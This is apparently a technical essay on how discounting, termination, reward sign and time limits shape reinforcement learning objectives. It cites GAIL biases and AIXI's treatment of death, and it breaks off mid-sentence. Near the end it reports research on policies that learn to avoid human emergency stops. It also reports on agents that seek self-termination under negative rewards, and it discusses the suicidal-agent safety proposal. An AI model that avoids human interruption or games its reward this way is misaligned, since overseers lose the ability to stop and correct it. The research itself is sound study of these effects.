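# Discount factors, termination and transition-dependent discounting as ways of specifying a reinforcement learning task

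## How discounting and termination turn a reward into a ranking of policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The designer of a task writes a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. To compare two ways of behaving over many steps, the designer must also decide how much later rewards count and when rewards stop counting. The designer usually sets the first with a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of future rewards at every step, and the second with termination, an ending after which no further reward counts. Changing either one can change which behaviour ranks best, even if the reward function stays the same.

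Economists treat the discount factor γ as a preference, a person's willingness to trade present for future consumption. In reinforcement learning, it is often a tuning parameter that keeps infinite sums finite and helps algorithms converge, as Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, call a discount inherent when it encodes something in the environment, such as an interest rate or a real risk of breakdown, and artificial when someone adds it to make the problem easier to solve. Both kinds enter the calculation in the same way, so an artificial discount alters the ranking of policies just as an inherent one does.

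### States, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent then receives a reward r(s,a,s'). A reward that depends only on s, a and s' is called a Markov reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

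A robot stands at the start of a corridor. It can immediately pick up a coin for a reward of 1, which ends the task, or it can step forward. One step along, it can take a prize behind a side door for a reward of 0.5, which also ends the task, or it can keep walking. If it keeps walking, it reaches the far end ten steps after the start and receives a reward of 2, and the task ends. All other rewards are zero. The three policies to compare are coin, door and walk.

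With a constant discount, the return of a trajectory is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second, and so on. The start-state value of a policy is its expected return from the start state, and ranking policies by that number gives the policy ordering. As Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the return also obeys a recursion: the return from now on equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. The expected value of that later return is the continuation value, so γ is the rate at which the agent trades the present step against everything after it. In the corridor the coin is worth 1, the door 0.5γ and the walk 2γ¹⁰. At γ = 0.99 these come to 1, about 0.50 and about 1.81, and the walk ranks first.

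Nothing forces the discount to be the same at every step. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, lets it depend on the whole transition, γ(s,a,s'), as part of a proposal to describe tasks with and without endings in one formalism. Write γ₁ for the discount on the first transition, γ₂ for the second, and so on. The return becomes

G = r₀ + γ₁r₁ + γ₁γ₂r₂ + γ₁γ₂γ₃r₃ + …

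Each reward is multiplied by the product of the discounts on the transitions before it. If these discounts all equal γ, this is constant discounting.

Termination can now be expressed as a discount of 0. Suppose the transition on which the robot takes the coin has discount 0. The coin's reward still counts in full because no discount precedes it. Every later reward is multiplied by that 0, so it contributes nothing to the return, whatever the robot does next. The older way to model termination, which Murphy uses, is an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and which gives reward 0 forever. Both methods produce the same return.

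Transition-dependent discounts make it easy to see how much termination affects the ranking of policies. Suppose the environment returns the robot to the start after every prize. If the three prize transitions have discount 0, the values do not change, and at γ = 0.99 the walk still ranks above the coin and the coin above the door. Changing those three discounts to 0.99, like every other transition, moves the walk from first place to last without changing any reward. The robot can now take the coin at every step, for a return of 100. The door gives 0.5 every second step, for a return of about 24.9, and the walk gives 2 every eleventh step, for a return of about 17.3.

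### The discount as a chance of ending

A constant γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the task continues after each step, without any impatience for reward. In this interpretation, the task is undiscounted, so every reward counts fully, but it has an added absorbing state with reward 0. After each step, regardless of state and action, the process moves to the absorbing state with probability 1−γ and otherwise continues as before.

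The first reward arrives for certain. The reward at step k arrives only if the process survives k draws in a row, each with probability γ, so it arrives with probability γᵏ. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) derives the same probability by calculating the chance that the process has ended before step k, which is (1−γ)(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) = 1−γᵏ, and subtracting it from 1. Because the draws are independent of everything the agent does, the expected contribution of step k is γᵏ times the reward expected there in the original task. Adding over all steps gives exactly the discounted value, so every policy has the same value in both tasks and the policy ordering is the same.

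The equality holds only for averages. A robot with a 5% chance of breaking down at each step reaches the far prize about 60% of the time, for an expected reward of 1.20. A robot that never breaks down but has its rewards discounted at γ = 0.95 reaches the prize every time, and the prize counts as 1.20. A designer who cares about the spread of outcomes as well as the mean would not treat these as the same task.

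Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a constant γ cannot describe real breakdowns whose chance depends on where the agent is or what it does. A transition-dependent discount can, because the same argument holds with a different survival probability on each transition. If one stretch of the corridor destroys half the robots that cross it and the rest is safe, the right discounts are 0.5 on that transition and 1 on the others, and the walk is worth exactly as much as the coin. Using a constant discount also requires the designer to know the breakdown rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) analyzes a breakdown rate that is constant but unknown. If the uncertainty about the rate follows a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, the chance of surviving to time t is (β/(β+t))ᵅ. This hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then much more slowly than any constant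 discount would.

The survival reading also gives γ a time scale. The expected number of steps before the process ends, counting the first, is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This number is called the effective horizon, and it is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) even classifies discounted problems as finite-horizon problems that people mistake for infinite-horizon ones. But the effective horizon is a scale rather than a cut-off, since a reward that far away still keeps a little over a third of its weight at both of these values of γ.

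Since γ applies per step, the horizon in real time depends on how long a step lasts. Murphy gives the example of steps of 0.1 seconds, for which γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of two seconds. *Economic Model Predictive Control* considers an industrial process that a controller samples once an hour and that has a 70% chance of lasting twenty years. This corresponds to a γ of about 0.999998 and an effective horizon of about 56 years. A common default like 0.99 would give the same controller a horizon of about four days. Even a seemingly harmless engineering change can alter which policy is preferred. If someone doubles the robot's control rate but leaves γ at 0.95, the walk takes twenty steps instead of ten, the discounted value of the far prize falls from 1.20 to 0.72, and the coin becomes the better choice.

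### Where the ranking reverses

In the corridor, the ranking of a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 ten steps later depends on γ. The later reward ranks higher when 2γ¹⁰ > 1, which requires γ to be above 2^(−1/10), or about 0.933. In general, a reward R that comes k steps later ranks above a smaller immediate reward r when γ exceeds (r/R)^(1/k). The ranking of the door and the walk also reverses, with the door ranking below the walk when γ is above about 0.857. The door always ranks below the coin.

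| γ | Coin | Door | Walk | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.21 | coin, door, walk |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.70 | coin, walk, door |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.48 | 1.20 | walk, coin, door |

Between the first row and the second the best policy stays the same and the order below it changes.

*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) notes that without discounting (γ = 1), rewards can be reordered in time without changing a policy's value, and that this fails for any γ below 1. Designers often use this difference to favor faster solutions. In Murphy's example, the only reward is 1 at a goal. With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal in 15 steps is worth 0.86 and reaching it in 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the shorter route ranks higher without an explicit penalty for time.

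*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that, in a deterministic environment, some reward function makes the optimal policy change with γ if and only if the environment can present a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Most environments of interest meet this condition. In a finite environment, however, the optimal policy can change only finitely many times, because the difference between two policies' values is a ratio of polynomials in γ and, unless the two always tie, changes sign only finitely often. Dewanto and Gallagher credit Smallwood (1966) with the result that the range of γ splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. A policy that is optimal throughout the last interval, which extends up to 1, is Blackwell optimal. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the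 same reasoning to show that the entire ranking of a finite set of policies stays fixed once γ passes some threshold.

Setting γ close enough to 1 would remedy this, but the threshold depends on the environment. It is 0.933 for this corridor and would be 0.993 if the far prize lay a hundred steps away, so a designer who does not know the corridor's length cannot tell whether a given γ is above or below the threshold.

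### Why postponing a penalty pays

If the prizes are replaced by penalties, the robot must take either a penalty of 1 at the start or a penalty of 2 at the far end. The values are −1 and −2γ¹⁰. The threshold is still 0.933, but the preferences are reversed, so below it the robot does better by walking to the larger penalty. At γ = 0.9, the penalty of 2 counts as only 0.70. When the two penalties are equal, there is no threshold, and any γ below 1 favours the later one.

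If the robot can keep postponing a bill, it may never pay it. Suppose a repair costs 10, and the robot can delay it by one step for a fee c. Paying now has value −10. Paying the fee now and the repair at the next step has value −c − 10γ. Delay is better whenever c is less than 10(1−γ), and the robot faces the same comparison at every step. With γ = 0.99 and a fee of 0.05, the condition holds, so the optimal policy pays the fee forever, at a discounted cost of 5. Without discounting, the fees add up to 10 after 200 steps, while the repair remains unpaid and the fees continue.

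Whether this counts as a mistake depends on where γ came from. If γ describes a real risk of breakdown, postponing a penalty is sensible. At γ = 0.9, there is a 65% chance that the robot will have broken down before it reaches a penalty ten steps away. If someone chose γ to help an algorithm converge, the robot will still be running when the penalty arrives, and the incentive to delay is an artefact of that choice. A robot that can end the task can avoid the penalty entirely instead of delaying it, so the sign of the rewards, and even a constant added to all of them, can matter in tasks that end.

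### What it means to express a task

So far "the ranking" has meant the full ordering of policies from best to worst, but a designer often wants less than that. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates what a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it, and distinguishes several senses in which a reward can convey it. The paper uses start-state value as the test throughout.

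The weakest requirement for a task specification is that it make one chosen policy optimal. This is easy to do with a reward of 0 when the agent follows that policy and −1 when it does anything else. The chosen policy then has value 0, and no policy can do better, regardless of the discount or where the task ends. The choice of γ would therefore hardly matter if specifying a task only meant making one policy optimal.

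A stronger demand is that every policy in a chosen set, and no other policy, be optimal. Abel and colleagues call the policies in this set acceptable. Suppose the designer of the corridor accepts the coin or the walk but not the door. With the given prizes, the coin and the walk tie only at γ = 0.933, so only that discount meets the demand. A looser version lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one, and any γ above 0.857 achieves that. Some sets cannot satisfy either version. For example, a complete policy specifies what the robot would do at the door, even if it always takes the coin and never gets there. Two coin policies that differ only at the door have the same start-state value under every reward and discount, so no specification can accept one and reject the other.

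The most demanding of the three is to reproduce an ordering over policies, including the order among the bad ones. Abel and colleagues motivate it with a small grid world that contains a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour but leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. This matters in practice because agents in training spend most of their time on policies that are not optimal. Abel and colleagues also consider orderings over individual trajectories. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares families of objectives by the policy orderings they can express, and finds, for example, an ordering that discounted Markov rewards can induce but long-run average reward cannot.

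Abel and colleagues treat γ as part of the environment for most of their analysis, so their designer adjusts only the reward. This restriction doesn't matter in the corridor, where raising the far prize from 2 to about 2.87 with γ fixed at 0.9 produces the same tie between coin and walk as γ = 0.933 did. Whether choosing the discount freely can ever achieve something that changing the reward could not depends on which of the three demands one makes. A richer discount can make new policy orderings possible even when it adds nothing for single optimal policies.

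## Reward sign and the incentive to end or prolong an episode

Adding the same number to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, but it can change the ordering of policies in a task that can end. The agent collects the added number only while an episode (one run of the task from start to termination) lasts, so policies with longer episodes collect more of it. In a continuing task, the ordering stays the same.

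### Adding a constant to every reward

Call the added number c. In a continuing task with a constant discount γ, every policy gains

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ)

The gain is the same whatever the agent does, so the ordering stands.

Now suppose the task ends after the agent has received T rewards. The gain stops there too, and comes to c(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ). Since T can vary from one episode to the next, the value of a policy changes by the expectation of this,

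c(1 − E[γᵀ])/(1−γ)

or by c·E[T] when γ = 1. A positive c therefore favours policies with long episodes and a negative c favours policies with short ones. In the corridor at γ = 0.95, the walk to the far prize was worth 1.20 and the coin 1. The coin ends the episode after one reward and the walk after eleven. A charge of just 0.03 per step lowers the coin to 0.97 and the walk to 0.94, and the coin now ranks first.

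The asymmetry arises because the absorbing state's reward stays at 0 when a constant c is added to every other reward. If the designer added c there too, the agent would keep receiving it after the episode ended, so every policy's return would change by c/(1−γ) and the ordering of policies would be preserved. Adding a lump sum of γc/(1−γ) to the last transition would have the same effect. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the ordering, since 0 stays 0.

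A larger example shows both the incentive to end an episode and the incentive to prolong it. An agent stands two steps from a pit and twelve steps from a goal. Falling into the pit ends the episode with −5, reaching the goal ends it with +5, and there is no discounting. Every step, including the last, also gives a reward b. Going to the pit is worth −5 + 2b and going to the goal is worth 5 + 12b, so the pit is better when b is below −1. The agent can also wander for 200 steps without ending the episode.

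| Step reward b | Pit | Goal | Wander | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −8 | −13 | −300 | pit |
| −0.5 | −6 | −1 | −100 | goal |
| 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | goal |
| +0.1 | −4.8 | 6.2 | 20 | wander |

If the designer sets the penalty at 1.5 per step to make the agent hurry, the agent heads for the pit. Adding a small bonus per step to keep it out of the pit leads it to avoid the goal as well. Discounting limits how much the agent can earn by wandering but doesn't remove the incentive to wander. An agent one step from the goal can take the 5 and finish, or turn away and collect b at every later step, which is worth γb/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 99b, so the agent does better by avoiding the goal if b is above about 0.05.

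### A robot that learned to fail quickly

Many reinforcement learning algorithms use temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimated value of a state towards the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. At termination there is no next state, so common software libraries use 0 for that value. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, argues that 0 is a neutral choice only if rewards average zero, and tests what happens when they don't.

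One test used a simulated double pendulum that the agent must keep upright. The original reward is positive, at most 10 per step, and the episode ends when the pendulum falls. Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, making them all negative, and trained twelve agents per setting for 2,000 episodes with each of two algorithms. With the original reward, the agents reached average returns of about 5,500 with one algorithm and 8,660 with the other. With the shifted reward, average returns for both algorithms ended at about 36 on the original scale, which means the pendulum fell after roughly four steps.

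Kobayashi says the offset should leave the optimal policy unchanged, citing a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell on reward shaping. The theorem allows a designer to add γψ(s') − ψ(s) to the reward on each transition, for any function ψ of the state, without changing which policy is optimal. A constant shift c has this form if ψ equals −c/(1−γ) in every state, including the absorbing state. The absorbing state must then also receive c, but here it received 0, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the same optimal policy. A well-balanced pendulum earns about 9.4 per step on the original scale and therefore about −0.6 after the shift. The agents that fell over had not failed to learn, because a long upright episode now gives a lower total reward than a quick fall.

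The same thing happened on hardware. Kobayashi's robot was a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar, and its task was to swing as widely as possible with all the joints moving together. The reward was negative at every step by design, and the episode ended as a failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. With the value after failure set to 0, the robot learned to trigger the overcurrent shutdown as fast as it could. The always-negative reward acted as a time penalty, although the task had no explicit one.

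To fix this, Kobayashi sets the value after termination deliberately low, whatever the sign of the rewards. With this change, the pendulum agents recovered to returns of about 6,000 and 8,100 under the negative reward, and the robot learned to swing. Kobayashi reasons that undervaluing an ending only makes the agent look for other endings, while overvaluing one can trap it in failure. This is sensible when most endings are failures, but when ending means success, the same rule pushes the agent away from what it should do. Kobayashi accepts some delay in learning as a result.

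### Learned rewards whose sign nobody chose

A designer who writes a reward by hand can check its sign, but an imitation learning algorithm has to infer what to reward from an expert's demonstrations. Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a classifier called the discriminator alongside the agent. The discriminator takes a state-action pair and outputs D, the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D, which encourages it to behave like the expert.

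Two formulas for this reward are common, −log(1−D) and log D. Both increase with D, so both give more reward to actions that look more like the expert's. But because D lies between 0 and 1, −log(1−D) is always positive and log D is always negative. At D = 0.5, where the discriminator assigns equal probability to the expert and the agent, they equal +0.69 and −0.69.

Neither formula applies after the episode ends, because there are no more actions for the discriminator to score. Every terminal state therefore has a value of 0 by default. Since −log(1−D) is positive, an agent rewarded with it gains by prolonging the episode. An agent rewarded with log D, which is negative, gains by ending the episode soon. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias, respectively.

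*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows survival bias in a task with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. An imitator goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of both the expert's and the imitator's moves, so the discriminator's output D is 1/2. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the imitator's, so D = 2/3. The reward is −ln(1 − D), which gives 0.69 for the move from 1 to 2 and 1.10 for the final move. The move back never occurs in the demonstrations and gets a reward of about 0. At γ = 0.99, the detour has a return of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's path. The expert's path has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73.

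Jena and colleagues reach a similar threshold for an agent that never finishes. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. The agent follows the expert up to the last step, then alternates forever between a wrong action and a right one. It loses the reward of R for finishing, but gets R at every second step starting with the next one, for a discounted return of γR/(1−γ²). This return is at least R when γ ≥ 0.618, however long the demonstration is. At γ = 0.99, it is about 50 times the reward for finishing.

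The bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues took Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, and replaced the discriminator with one that output a constant 0.5. The agent saw no demonstrations and received the same positive reward at every step. It reached a score of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions. Staying upright is much of the task in Hopper, so an agent rewarded only for prolonging the episode can appear to imitate the expert. A good score with the reward −log(1−D) on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

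The advantage disappears on tasks with the opposite requirement. Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a Kuka robot arm at a table with three blocks. One task was to reach a given block in as few frames as possible, and another was to push one block up against another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded the demonstrations. Given 600 demonstrations, an agent trained with the reward −log(1−D) and no special treatment of episode endings completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour.

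Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, turned the three-state example into two diagnostic tests. The agent can alternate between two states until a horizon of ten steps, or end the episode early by leaving from the second state. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the agent should stay. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so it should leave at the first chance. They trained each algorithm on demonstrations from an optimal expert, with 15 random seeds. Two of three public implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. All three nominally run the same algorithm, so a researcher comparing them on a single task with early endings could easily mistake the effect of the sign convention for a difference in quality.

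Learning from preferences, in which a person compares pairs of behaviours and the algorithm fits a reward to the choices, has a related gap. The implementation that Freire and colleagues tested compared segments of equal length and ignored whether a segment led to an early ending. In the EarlyTerm tasks, all such segments have the same total reward, so the comparisons carried no information and the agent kept the reward from its random initialisation. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance.

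### Learning a reward for the end

Kostrikov and colleagues proposed to stop assuming that the absorbing state is worth 0 and to learn its reward like any other. Their algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, adds one extra number to the description of each state, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. It then appends a transition from the absorbing state to itself at the end of every finished episode, both the expert's and the agent's. The discriminator now judges these transitions too and produces a reward r_abs for being finished. The return from the last real step becomes

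r_last + γr_abs/(1−γ)

Being "finished" earns a high reward when it is a mark of expert behaviour, as when the expert finishes early and the agent is still wandering. If the expert stays upright and the agent keeps falling, the reward is low because being "finished" marks the agent. The formula also includes the lump sum from the derivation above, so adding a constant to every learned reward, including r_abs, no longer affects the ordering. Kostrikov and colleagues found that inserting the lump sum directly was much less stable than letting the value estimates build up through the repeated transition. With the learned reward, the Kuka arm quickly learned both tasks from the same human demonstrations.

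Jena and colleagues object that one absorbing state cannot represent several kinds of ending. For example, a robot can finish by picking up a glass or by breaking it, and Discriminator-Actor-Critic sends both episodes to the same absorbing state. The discriminator still scores the last real action, but at γ = 0.99 the absorbing state's reward counts 99 times as much as the reward for a single step. If the expert always finishes, an agent can collect nearly all of that reward by finishing in any way.

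The experiments testing this used five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In the other three, failure can also end it. In GoToDoor, opening any of the four coloured doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door before the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode either way. In DistShift, entering lava ends the episode. Each method received 1,000 expert demonstrations of about ten steps, and the table gives success rates over 60 test episodes from three random seeds.

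| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1−D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The score of 0.26 in GoToDoor is close to the 0.25 that an agent would get by opening a door at random, as the objection predicts. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the original algorithm, because Jena and colleagues wrote their own version that learns only from fresh experience, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues designed theirs to reuse old experience. This difference may partly explain the slower learning that Jena and colleagues observed, but the confusion between endings follows from the construction and should affect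 both versions.

The last row is the paper's own proposal, a neutral reward equal to the sum of the two older formulas. It is positive when the discriminator assigns the expert the higher probability and negative otherwise. When an agent loops, the penalty for each wrong action cancels the reward for the next right one, and an agent that ends the episode early gives up positive rewards it could have had. The improvement over plain log D is small in GoToDoor, about two episodes in 60, and more convincing in DistShift.

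Their argument assumes a discriminator that gives a reward of +R for the expert's action and −R for others. Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out that in practice, the discriminator easily distinguishes the clumsy agent from the expert early in training. Nearly all rewards from the same formula are then negative, and the agent learns to end the episode before it has learned anything else. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight formulas on six simulated control tasks with five expert demonstrations. It found this effect to be severe on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, walking and hopping tasks in which a bad enough posture ends the episode. The neutral reward scored between −0.004 and 0.014 on these tasks, on a scale where 0 is the bottom and 1 is roughly the expert's level. Plain log D did equally badly. The always-positive −log(1−D)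 scored between 1.01 and 1.10, as did three other positive formulas as simple as D itself.

All eight formulas did well on HalfCheetah and Reacher. Episodes in both tasks have a fixed length T, so adding a constant to the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount. The formulas differ by more than a constant, but their signs stop mattering when the agent cannot end the episode, and most of the difference in performance disappears. Wang's results and those of Jena and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the neutral reward worked where the expert's episodes ended in success and failed where episodes ended in falls. The average sign of the neutral reward depends on the discriminator's accuracy, and on the falling tasks it was negative when the sign mattered.

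### Choosing the sign by hand

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still mostly deal with the problem by picking a reward sign to suit the task. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) train simulated drivers with the neutral formula on recorded traffic. A vehicle's episode ends when it collides or leaves the road. The discriminator is usually right, so the average reward is negative, and they report that this often drives agents to end the episode as fast as possible by colliding or leaving the road. Earlier work had added a fixed 5 to every reward. Konstantinidis and colleagues found that a fixed number does not carry over between experiments, because a better discriminator gives lower rewards, which weakens the agent's incentive to avoid a collision. They instead recompute the offset in every training round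 as a target average reward minus the current average.

The paper describes the older offset as encouraging survival without changing which behaviour is optimal with respect to the discriminator. By the derivation above, an offset cannot do both in a task that ends. The paper adjusts the offset because its size affects how hard the policy tries to stay on the road, which shows that the offset is part of the task. The target average now sets how bad a crash is.

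In manipulation tasks, the preferred per-step reward is negative, since the robot should finish as quickly as possible. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a large pretrained robot model with a reward learned from demonstrations. The conventional reinforcement learning methods it compares against receive −1 per step on tasks from the MimicGen benchmark, and an episode ends when the robot succeeds. In contrast, *HuMBLE* (2026), a system for humanoid walking, adds a constant positive survival reward at each step to discourage premature termination and keep the total reward positive.

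Designers must also choose the sign of rewards fitted to human preferences. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, note that adding a constant to their estimated returns doesn't change which of two behaviours a person prefers, so the preferences don't determine the sign. In a simulated aircraft, they use negative rewards for the landing task, where the episode usually ends in success, and positive rewards for two fixed-length tasks, where they consider the choice arbitrary.

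An ending can shape behaviour even if the designer attaches no reward to it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies robots that a human expert can interrupt with an emergency stop. In one experiment, the stop ended the episode and the additional reward for interventions was always zero. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, because a stop cut off all later reward. Its success rate at the task collapsed. The paper's remedy is to treat the stop as a truncation, so that the value of the next state still counts. Other designers cut off future reward on purpose, to enforce constraints.

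All these choices require someone to know in advance whether ending the episode is good or bad. Kostrikov and colleagues wanted to spare users this requirement. In tasks with both good and bad endings, a single reward sign cannot distinguish between them.

### Death as missing probability

The same zero appears in the theory of AIXI, an idealised mathematical model of a general-purpose reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI has no episodes and no explicit terminal state. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler programs more weight, updates the weights as observations arrive, and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it to study what a very capable reward-maximiser would do.

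Some of the programs in AIXI's collection stop producing output at some point, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Their predictions are therefore semimeasures: after a given history and action, the probabilities of all possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. A percept is an observation together with a reward. The shortfall is

L = 1 − Σ ν(e | history, action)

where ν is the environment's predictive distribution and the sum runs over all percepts e. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret L as the probability that the agent dies at this step. Dying here means that no further percept arrives. Since a policy is a rule that turns histories ending in a percept into actions, an agent without a next percept cannot act again.

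They then show that this is equivalent to a more familiar model, in which the environment has an added death percept with reward 0. This percept has probability L at each step, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it repeats forever once it has occurred. The expected return can be split into histories without the death percept and histories that have reached it. The first group has the same probabilities and rewards as before, and the second adds nothing because its rewards are 0. So every policy has the same value in both environments. An agent with some probability missing from its predictions therefore behaves as if death were an absorbing state with reward 0, even though this 0 appears nowhere in its specification.

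Suppose an agent knows its true environment and one of its available actions leads to certain death, which has value 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some other action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so the agent avoids death. If all rewards are negative, every action that keeps the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent takes the fatal one. Subtracting 1 from every reward can therefore turn an agent that always avoids certain death into one that always seeks it. This happens even to an agent that used to receive 0.9 at every step, close to the maximum, because it now receives −0.1 at every step and death still has value 0.

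These two theorems concern certain death and rewards of one sign, but adding a constant to the rewards can change the ordering of policies before any reward changes sign. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending the episode before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always playing safe has value 1, and always taking the risk has value 2/3. Adding c to both rewards changes these values to 1 + c and (2 + c)/3, so the risky policy is better when c is below −1/2. At c = −1/2 the rewards are 0.5 and 1.5, both still positive.

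Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the sign of the rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards and no way to end itself would behave normally, because adding a constant to every reward makes no difference when the agent cannot end the episode. If it became capable enough to destroy itself, it would have an incentive to do so instead of improving itself further. With this device, nobody would have to specify or enforce a limit that a clever agent might get round. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself hazardous and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself would be a serious design problem. Kobayashi's robot had a small-scale version of this problem when it ended its episodes by overloading its motors.

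An agent that has to learn which environment it is in may also underestimate its risk of death. Each time AIXI survives a step that could have killed it, it gains evidence that death was impossible. Only dying could provide evidence of the danger, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated probability of death goes to zero along the course of action it follows, whatever the true risk. The estimate can remain high for actions it never takes. An agent that always stays away from a cliff edge, for example, gathers no evidence that jumping is safe.

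All of this assumes that the missing probability represents death, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is the only natural interpretation. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. If a program stops making predictions, that might only mean that the hypothesis doesn't cover what comes next, leaving the agent ignorant of it. On this interpretation, a semimeasure represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability to possible futures. To get a single value from the set, they use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of the expected value that here equals the lowest expected value over the set.

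If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future is one with reward 0 forever, and the pessimistic value equals the standard one. Wyeth and Hutter prove this equality, which explains why the two readings were easy to confuse. With other rewards, the two values can differ. In the two-action example the lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst case after the missing prediction is a reward of 1 at every later step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, which is more than the safe policy's value of 1. Adding c to both rewards also raises the worst case by c, so the safe policy is worth 1 + c and the risky one 4/3 + c, and their order is the same for every c. A pessimistic agent would have no reason to seek an ending merely because its rewards were negative, since it would expect the lowest reward to continue forever. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify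 assuming the worst. Their framework also allows a utility function that assigns a value directly to each finished history, in which case the designer has to state what an ending is worth.

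## Time limits: when an interruption is treated as an ending

Training programs usually stop an agent after a fixed number of steps and restart it, so that it sees more of its environment and doesn't stay stuck in one place. Often the task itself hasn't ended. A robot that is learning to walk, for example, could keep walking, and the designer wants it to. This kind of outside interruption is called a truncation, while an ending that is part of the task is called a termination. A learning algorithm that treats a truncation as a termination learns a different task from the one the designer intended.

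### Two targets for the last step

The target that temporal-difference learning sets for a state's value V(s) includes another estimate, the continuation value V(s') of the next state. Using an estimate in this way is called bootstrapping. At a time limit there are two possible targets:

- r, if the limit counts as a termination
- r + γV(s'), if it counts as a truncation

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and γ = 0.99. Every state is then worth 1/(1−0.99) = 100. The second target gives this value, since 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but the first gives 1. With the first target, the value of a state k steps before the limit becomes (1−0.99ᵏ)/0.01, which is about 9.6 for ten steps and 63 for a hundred. These values are correct for a task in which all reward stops at the limit.

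An agent usually can't see how much time is left, so the same state receives a target of 1 in some updates and a much larger one in others, and its estimate settles somewhere between. If the agent stays in one state for a whole episode of T steps, one update in T omits the continuation value, and the estimate settles where

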